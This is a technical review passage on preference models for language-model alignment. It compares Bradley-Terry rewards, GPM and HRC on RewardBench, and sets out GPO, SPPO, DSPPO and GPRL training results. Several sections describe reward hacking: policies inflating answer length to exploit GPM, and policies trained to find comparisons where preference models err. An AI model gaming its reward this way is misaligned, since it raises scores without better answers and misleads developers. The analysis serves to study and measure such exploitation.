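To test their own HRC model, which adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score, Huang and colleagues trained BT and GPM again from scratch. They used the Skywork data and the same two smaller base models, and their code builds on the official GPM code. The learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and maximum input length all match the original settings. They tried GPM with 2 and 4 numbers per response, and HRC with the same sizes plus a reward. These are the average scores:

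| Benchmark | Base model | BT | GPM, 2 | GPM, 4 | HRC, 2+1 | HRC, 4+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | 79.76 | 80.99 | 80.79 | 82.20 | 81.78 |
| RewardBench | Llama-3.1-8B | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.08 | 91.84 | 91.99 |
| RewardBench 2 | Gemma-2B | 55.93 | 55.32 | 56.40 | 57.63 | 57.12 |
| RewardBench 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.10 | 70.08 | 69.69 | 70.95 | 70.67 |

When Huang and colleagues retrained the Gemma models, GPM's best margin over BT on RewardBench fell from 7.44 points to 1.23. Nearly four fifths of this drop came from a stronger BT baseline, which rose from 74.85 to 79.76. The rest came from a lower best score for GPM, partly because they did not try the 6-number model that had done best originally. GPM scored slightly higher in the retraining at the two sizes that both groups trained, so the smaller margin is not due to a poorly trained GPM.

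Most of the BT improvement was in Chat, where the Gemma model rose from 67.32 to 81.56. This suggests that the original BT model had a specific problem with ordinary conversation, and that much of the 7.44-point gap reflects this problem rather than a general weakness of scalar rewards.

One possible cause is the temperature. Huang and colleagues trained all their models, including BT, with a temperature of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues list that value only for GPM, and they write the BT loss without a temperature, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1. At 0.1, the same change in rewards changes the predicted log-odds ten times as much as at 1. With a low learning rate and only two epochs, a BT model at temperature 1 might therefore not have finished learning. A lower temperature doesn't let a BT model represent any new preferences, because its rewards can be as large as necessary.

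This is an inference, since neither group reports training BT at both temperatures. The Llama results count against it somewhat, because that BT baseline barely changed, from 90.56 to 90.46. If temperature is the explanation, it must matter much more for the smaller model. Training BT at both temperatures with several random seeds would test this and take little compute.

The Llama comparison held up better. GPM still led on RewardBench, but by 0.68 points instead of 1.34. The gain was again concentrated in Chat, where GPM scored 92.74 and BT 89.11. BT was slightly ahead on Safety and Reasoning.

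GPM has almost no advantage over BT on RewardBench 2. On most of the benchmark's items, a model must pick the one correct response out of four, which is harder than choosing between two. With Gemma, GPM scored 0.61 points below BT with 2 numbers per response and 0.47 above it with 4. With Llama, the 2-number model tied with BT and the 4-number model scored 0.41 below it. The 2-number Llama model's results varied by domain. It scored 3.23 points above BT on Focus and 1.90 above on Factuality, but 2.18 below on Math and 1.96 below on Ties, where several answers are equally valid.

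Neither benchmark can show the benefit of representing cycles. A single pair cannot contain a cycle, and a set of correct and incorrect responses can be ranked with the correct ones on top. In principle, a BT model could answer every item correctly. If GPM does better, it must be for another reason, such as the extra flexibility of its final layer or the effect of its loss on training.

### Whether a separate reward helps

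In the same experiments, both versions of HRC beat both versions of GPM on both benchmarks, for each base model. The margins between the best versions are small, from 0.85 to 1.23 points, and the two benchmarks tested the same trained models, so they are not independent replications. Still, the consistency of HRC's lead makes a real improvement fairly likely. Since these benchmarks only require ranking, the improvement presumably comes from the added reward rather than better handling of cycles.

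Huang and colleagues emphasize HRC's results on Ties, which they take as evidence that it handles "complex, non-strict preferences" well. This evidence is weak, because the domain has only 102 items and HRC leads the best GPM by 0.98 points, or one item, with both base models.

Huang and colleagues' artificial test, which includes a dominant response and a cycle, examines the structure more directly. Each prompt gives six comparisons, three within the cycle and three involving the dominant response. A model that gets the dominant response right and guesses within the cycle scores 75 percent on average, and they saw the first stage of learning end at that score. A BT model could get at most five of six right, or 83.3 percent. To score higher, a model has to represent the dominant response and the whole cycle together. HRC did this more accurately than a two-block GPM, but here too the criterion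 changes from pair to pair.

### The missing pair preference model

GPM needs fewer runs than a pair preference model, but Zhang and colleagues' results tables include only BT and GPM, so they do not show how GPM and a pair preference model compare in accuracy. GPM might be less accurate on close calls, but it might also gain accuracy because it has no order effects. The retraining does not settle this either, since it compares only BT, GPM and HRC.

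A direct test would be to train a pair preference model on the same Skywork comparisons, starting from the same base models, and average its scores over both orders of the responses. The Chat-Hard category would be especially useful, because its responses can differ in small details that are easier to spot side by side.

### How common cycles are

Neither paper measures how often people's preferences form cycles. Zhang and colleagues cite the psychologist Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*, along with later work on random choice. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that preferences mix rankings and cycles, and illustrate this with the board game Stratego, where a marshal outranks a miner, a miner can defuse a mine, and a mine destroys a marshal. The artificial datasets can't show how common cycles are, because the researchers selected responses that would form them.

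Measuring the rate is difficult because mistakes also produce cycles. Suppose that three responses have a true ranking, and that a judge gets each comparison wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The judge's choices form a cycle in two cases: when only the comparison between the best and worst response is wrong, or when that one is right and the other two are wrong. The total probability is

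$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's choices with one human annotator's on 500 pairs of responses, and the two disagreed on 58, or 11.6 percent. If a judge made mistakes at that rate, about 10 percent of triples would look cyclic even if none were. If the responses were equally good and the judge chose at random, the figure would be 25 percent.

A real cycle in a population may not look very different. If each response beats the next two times in three, as in the example with three annotators, collecting one vote on each pair gives a cycle with probability

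$$\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

That is only 8 percentage points more than coin flips would produce. To tell the two apart for a particular prompt, researchers would need many votes on each of the three pairs, with the same instructions every time.

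## Training a language model with the preference scores

General Preference Optimization (GPO) trains a policy to write responses that score well against the policy's own other responses. It starts from an existing chat model and repeats four steps:

1. For each prompt $x$, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes $K$ responses.
2. The preference model scores each response against the whole batch, and GPO takes the average:
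$$\hat{s}(y_i) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} s(y_i \succ y_j \mid x).$$
3. GPO fits a new policy $\pi$ so that the change in each response's log-probability matches its average score, by minimizing
$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_t(y_i \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\hat{s}(y_i)\right)^2.$$
4. The new policy replaces the old one.

Responses with a positive average become more likely and those with a negative average less likely. A smaller $\beta$ means a larger change.

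### Differences from SPPO

GPO modifies Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Yue Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024. Both use the same loop, but SPPO's target is the response's average win probability minus one half. GPO's target is the average log-odds, which gives lopsided wins more influence. Suppose one response beats three others 99, 40 and 40 percent of the time, and a second response beats each of them 70 percent of the time. SPPO would favor the second response because its average win probability is higher (0.70 against 0.60), while GPO would favor the first because its average log-odds is higher (1.26 against 0.85).

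GPO also works with a BT reward model. The average score is then the response's reward minus the average reward of the batch.

Step 3 leaves out a term. The new probabilities have to sum to 1, so an exact update would subtract $\log Z$ from the target, where $Z = \sum_y \pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat{s}(y)/\beta}$. This sum runs over every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Zhang and colleagues replace $\log Z$ with zero, on the grounds that late in training the policy is near equilibrium and all average scores are close to zero. (They write $Z$ without $\beta$ in the exponent, which is exact only for $\beta = 1$.)

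That argument doesn't cover the early iterations, or small values of $\beta$, which magnify the scores. A better reason for omitting $\log Z$ is that it is the same for every response to a prompt. At the start of each iteration the new policy equals the old one, so subtracting a constant from the target doesn't change the expected gradient. The omission matters only once the new policy has moved some distance from the old one.

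### GPO on a three-way cycle

Take the cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a raw score of 0.866. If the policy produces the three responses with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, their average scores are

$$\hat{s}(A) = 0.866\,(b - c), \qquad \hat{s}(B) = 0.866\,(c - a), \qquad \hat{s}(C) = 0.866\,(a - b).$$

When the three responses have equal shares, their average scores are all zero and GPO does not change the policy. This equal mixture is the von Neumann winner, meaning that no opponent beats it on average. With shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the averages are 0, −0.217 and +0.217, and C's share grows because C beats the most common response.

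An exact update with $\beta = 1$ changes the shares to 49.4, 19.9 and 30.7 percent. A's average is now negative too, because C has become more common than B. As C's share keeps growing, B eventually starts to gain, and the policy circles around the equal mixture.

When the shares are unequal, every exact update moves the policy a little further from the equal mixture, so it does not settle there. The product $abc$ is largest when the shares are equal. The three average scores always sum to zero, so multiplying the shares by $e^{\hat{s}}$ leaves the product unchanged. Normalizing then divides the product by $Z^3$, which lowers it because $Z$ is greater than 1 when the shares are unequal (here it is 1.012).

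The convergence theorem in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* is consistent with this, because it concerns the average of all the policies, $\bar{\pi}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \pi_t$. It assumes that scores are bounded, that the network can represent each update exactly, and that $\beta$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$. Then

$$\max_{\pi}\, s(\pi \succ \bar{\pi}_T) = O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}\right),$$

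so the best possible opponent's advantage over the average policy shrinks toward zero. The printed proof has a stray $\rho/2$ near the end, where $\rho$ is the bound on the scores, but the correct conversion removes it and the theorem holds.

To use the average policy, a developer would keep every checkpoint and pick one at random for each prompt. Zhang and colleagues instead evaluate the policy after each of three iterations, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those policies.

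### Results on AlpacaEval 2.0

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. For each prompt, a judge model compares the trained model's answer with GPT-4-turbo's, and the win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model wins. Judges tend to favor long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for this.

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with SPPO and GPO, using BT and GPM preference models of two sizes. Before training, its win rate was 23.34 percent, its length-controlled win rate 23.07 percent and its average answer length 1,959. These are the results after three iterations, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge:

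| Preference model | Method | Win rate, BT | Win rate, GPM | Length-controlled, BT | Length-controlled, GPM | Length, BT | Length, GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SPPO | 42.12 | 45.61 | 40.01 | 36.06 | 2,136 | 2,498 |
| 2B | GPO | 44.20 | 48.25 | 42.21 | 37.74 | 2,151 | 2,582 |
| 8B | SPPO | 40.92 | 41.64 | 42.55 | 39.45 | 1,948 | 2,385 |
| 8B | GPO | 38.56 | 41.54 | 40.37 | 38.98 | 1,969 | 3,249 |

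The paper and the two later papers discussed below give lengths in tokens, but the figures are probably in characters, the unit AlpacaEval normally reports.

GPM and BT can be compared in 12 matched cases, covering two model sizes, two methods and three iterations. GPM has the higher plain win rate in all 12, but the higher length-controlled win rate in only 2, both after the first iteration. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, GPM leads in all 12 on plain win rate and in 4 on length-controlled win rate. The models trained with GPM give longer answers in every case, so length probably explains much of their advantage in plain win rate.

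GPO beats SPPO in 10 of 12 comparisons on both measures, and the exceptions are all at iteration 3 with the 8B models. The improvement appears with BT rewards as well as with GPM, so it doesn't depend on representing cycles. It might come from the log-odds target, or from larger steps, since log-odds cover a wider range than win probabilities.

### Longer answers

The worst case is GPO with the 8B GPM. Between the second and third iterations, average length rose from 2,115 to 3,249, and both win rates fell. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers in 80 two-turn conversations on a 10-point scale, the score dropped from 8.13 to 7.54, below the untrained model's 8.03. But GPT-4o-mini's plain win rate for the same model rose from 60.37 to 67.48 percent, so a developer relying on it alone would have missed the problem.

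Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognizing comprehensive answers, which are naturally longer, and that the length correction penalizes them. This could partly explain the results with the 2B model, where GPM beat BT on MT-Bench in 4 of 6 comparisons. With the 8B model, GPM lost all 6, and the simpler explanation is that the policy learned to exploit a preference for length in GPM.

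They also tried a length-normalized version, LN-GPO, which divides the change in log-probability by the length of the response. After one iteration with the 2B models, the length-controlled win rate was 45.55 percent with GPM and 45.51 percent with BT. Ordinary GPO had reached 55.66 and 53.15 percent at the same stage with the same judge, but they still take the LN-GPO results as a sign that length normalization can help. The answers did not get shorter either, with GPM's averaging 2,112 in length, compared with 2,102 before.

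This is not very surprising, because LN-GPO sets a target for the change per token and has no length penalty. If a long and a short response have the same positive score, the long one gets a larger total boost. The lower win rates could also reflect a poorly tuned step size.

### The 2026 rerun with SPPO

Huang and colleagues ran SPPO for three iterations on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with five responses per prompt. They compared BT, GPM with 4 numbers per response, and their HRC model, which adds an ordinary reward to GPM's score. These are the results at iteration 3, with GPT-4o-mini judging AlpacaEval. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against an older GPT-4 on a set of difficult prompts.

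| Preference model | Training | Length-controlled | Length | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | BT + SPPO | 40.08 | 2,049 | 40.9 | 8.08 |
| Gemma-2B | GPM + SPPO | 40.25 | 2,168 | 42.1 | 7.70 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC + SPPO | 43.00 | 2,191 | 43.6 | 8.11 |
| Gemma-2B | HRC + DSPPO | 44.75 | 2,111 | 46.8 | 8.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BT + SPPO | 40.56 | 2,165 | 43.7 | 7.99 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPM + SPPO | 41.14 | 2,210 | 41.2 | 7.55 |
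| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC + SPPO | 40.62 | 2,245 | 44.6 | 8.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HRC + DSPPO | 41.90 | 2,171 | 44.7 | 7.86 |

GPM's answers were 119 and 45 longer than BT's here, compared with 362 and 437 in the original SPPO runs, so training with GPM doesn't always make answers much longer. With these smaller gaps, GPM had a slightly higher length-controlled win rate than BT in 5 of 6 comparisons across the three iterations, but it scored lower than BT on Arena-Hard in 4 of 6.

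Both GPM policies ended with MT-Bench scores below the untrained model's 8.07. The worst GPO run did too, but it also gave long answers, which these policies did not. MT-Bench scores are noisy, though. Umer and colleagues report 8.03 for GPO with the 8B GPM, the same combination that scored 7.54 in the original paper.

HRC improved on GPM in most columns. Huang and colleagues describe GPM's longer answers as signs of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score without getting better. But HRC's answers were even longer under the same training method.

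The last row for each model uses Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO), which changes the balance between HRC's reward part $s_T$ and vector part $s_C$ over time:

$$s_t = s_T + s_C + \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\,(s_T - s_C).$$

The idea is to teach the overall ranking first and the cycles later. With the default $\lambda = 1$, the vector part has a weight of 0 in the first iteration, 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third, while the reward's weight falls from 2 to 1.58. A three-iteration run therefore never gets close to equal weights. DSPPO's convergence theorem also applies only to the average policy over many iterations.

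With the Llama preference model, the length-controlled win rate was 38.66 percent at $\lambda = -1$, 40.62 percent at $\lambda = 0$ and 41.90 percent at $\lambda = 1$. The run at $\lambda = -1$ starts with the vector part alone. These results may show that the order matters, as Huang and colleagues believe, but they are equally consistent with a lower weight on the vector part being better throughout. A run with a constant low weight would test this.

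### Normalizing each block separately

The largest reported gain comes from General Preference Reinforcement Learning (GPRL), which Umer and colleagues introduced in May 2026. It builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the group. GPRL samples eight responses and keeps GPM's blocks apart for longer than GPO does:

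1. In each block $l$, it averages a response's payoffs against the other seven, which gives $\hat{s}_l(y_i)$.
2. It subtracts the group's mean in that block and divides by the group's standard deviation.
3. It adds up the normalized values and uses the total as the response's reward.

Step 2 prevents a block with large payoffs from outweighing the others. GPRL also has a drift controller, which tracks each block's share of the variance in scores. When the shares move too far from their starting values, the controller reduces the weight of the blocks whose shares have grown and strengthens the penalty for departing from the original model.

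Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Umer and colleagues report these results after three epochs with 8B preference models and GPT-4-turbo as the judge:

| Reward | Length-controlled | Length |
|---|---|---|
| BT, ordinary GRPO | 41.92 | 1,893 |
| GPM, one block | 44.21 | 1,738 |
| GPM, three blocks normalized together | 52.34 | 2,104 |
| GPM, three blocks normalized separately, no controller | 52.84 | 1,742 |
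| GPM, three blocks normalized separately, with controller | 56.51 | 1,600 |

The full method had a plain win rate of 48.33 percent, against 40.51 percent for GRPO with BT. Its lead was therefore 7.8 points before the length correction and 14.6 after it. GPRL also led on MT-Bench (8.33 against 7.69) and on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests (37.98 against 35.41). On Arena-Hard v2 it scored 1.3 percent against 0.8, a difference of two or three of the 500 prompts.

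The training runs capped responses at 512 tokens, or very roughly 2,000 to 2,500 characters, which would have discouraged the growth in length seen with GPO. But GRPO with BT had the same cap, so it alone cannot explain why GPRL's answers were shorter. The comparison with GPO is less controlled, because its AlpacaEval figures are identical to those in the original paper and so probably come from there.

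Using several blocks did not prevent reward hacking by itself. Without the controller, the length-controlled win rate fell from 55.92 percent after two epochs to 47.82 percent after five. With the controller, it was 56.47 percent after five. GPRL's lead over other methods may be smaller for stronger policies. On Gemma-2-9B, GPRL reached 74.31 percent, compared with a published 72.4 percent for SimPO, a simpler method that trains directly on preference pairs.

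### Whether the gain comes from cycles

Neither GPO nor GPRL trains the policy on a cycle directly. Both average over a batch, which gives each response one number per block, so the responses can always be ranked within a block. If the batch contains a balanced cycle in equal shares, every average is zero. Cycles affect training only because the ranking can change with the batch, as when C gained on A in the worked example. With a BT reward, the ranking of two responses is the same in every batch.

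GPRL's gain could therefore come from rankings that adapt to what the policy currently writes, or from several separate signals that are harder to exploit all at once. The second explanation would not require cyclic preferences, so several ordinary rewards, each normalized separately, might work just as well.

In the row with blocks normalized together, normalization only divides everything by a common number, because payoffs are skew-symmetric and each block's average over the group is already zero. Apart from any adjustments by the controller, the policy is then training on GPM's total score, a single number per response. This version accounts for 10.4 of the 14.6 points gained over BT, and separate normalization adds the other 4.2.

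The meaning of the separate blocks is also somewhat uncertain. Umer and colleagues describe them as roughly distinguishable axes, such as helpfulness against verbosity, but their runs gave all blocks equal weight and disabled the prompt-dependent gate. With equal weights, replacing two blocks with their sum and difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, doesn't change any preference score. If the preference model was also trained this way, its loss would be the same for both sets of axes, even though normalizing each block separately would give different results.

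A useful test would be to score every response against one fixed average embedding instead of against the current batch. Each block would then be an ordinary reward that cannot represent a cycle. If the results were still as good, the benefit would come from having several signals.

### Whether a more flexible model is easier to exploit

Training pushes a policy toward responses that the preference model overrates, so the preference model's largest errors matter more than its average accuracy. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) gives a toy argument that general preference models can be more vulnerable for this reason.

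Suppose there are $K$ responses with true rewards $r_i$, that response $i$ beats $j$ with probability $\frac{1}{2} + r_i - r_j$, and that $n$ annotators judge every pair. An unrestricted preference model estimates each pair's probability from that pair's $n$ votes alone. A reward model can estimate $r_i$ from all $K-1$ comparisons that involve response $i$, so much of the noise cancels out. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error in any pair is at most

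$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}} \ \text{ (unrestricted)}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}} \ \text{ (reward)}.$$

The first bound is larger by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{K}$. For 64 responses, 100 votes per pair and $\delta = 0.05$, the bounds are 0.24 and 0.05.

The argument compares upper bounds, so the actual errors may differ by less. It also assumes that a reward model can represent the true preferences, which rules out cycles.

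GPM is much closer to a reward model than to the unrestricted estimator. For 64 responses, the unrestricted estimator must learn 2,016 separate probabilities. A GPM with three blocks describes the same responses with 384 numbers, and a BT model uses 64. In both models a shared network produces these numbers, so GPM, like the BT model, can pool evidence across comparisons. GPM's extra flexibility may still reduce accuracy somewhat when preferences form a ranking, but the reduction should depend mainly on the number of blocks, and the $\sqrt{K}$ factor does not carry over.

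The experiments in the same paper show that a GPM has errors for a policy to find, but not whether it has more of them than a BT model, because they didn't include a BT model. Formenti and colleagues trained five simplified GPMs with 16 numbers per response, then trained two policies to find comparisons on which the five disagree. The GPMs' average prediction was wrong on 24.3 percent of all held-out comparisons and on 40.6 percent of the tenth with the most disagreement. Another language model supplied the correct answers.
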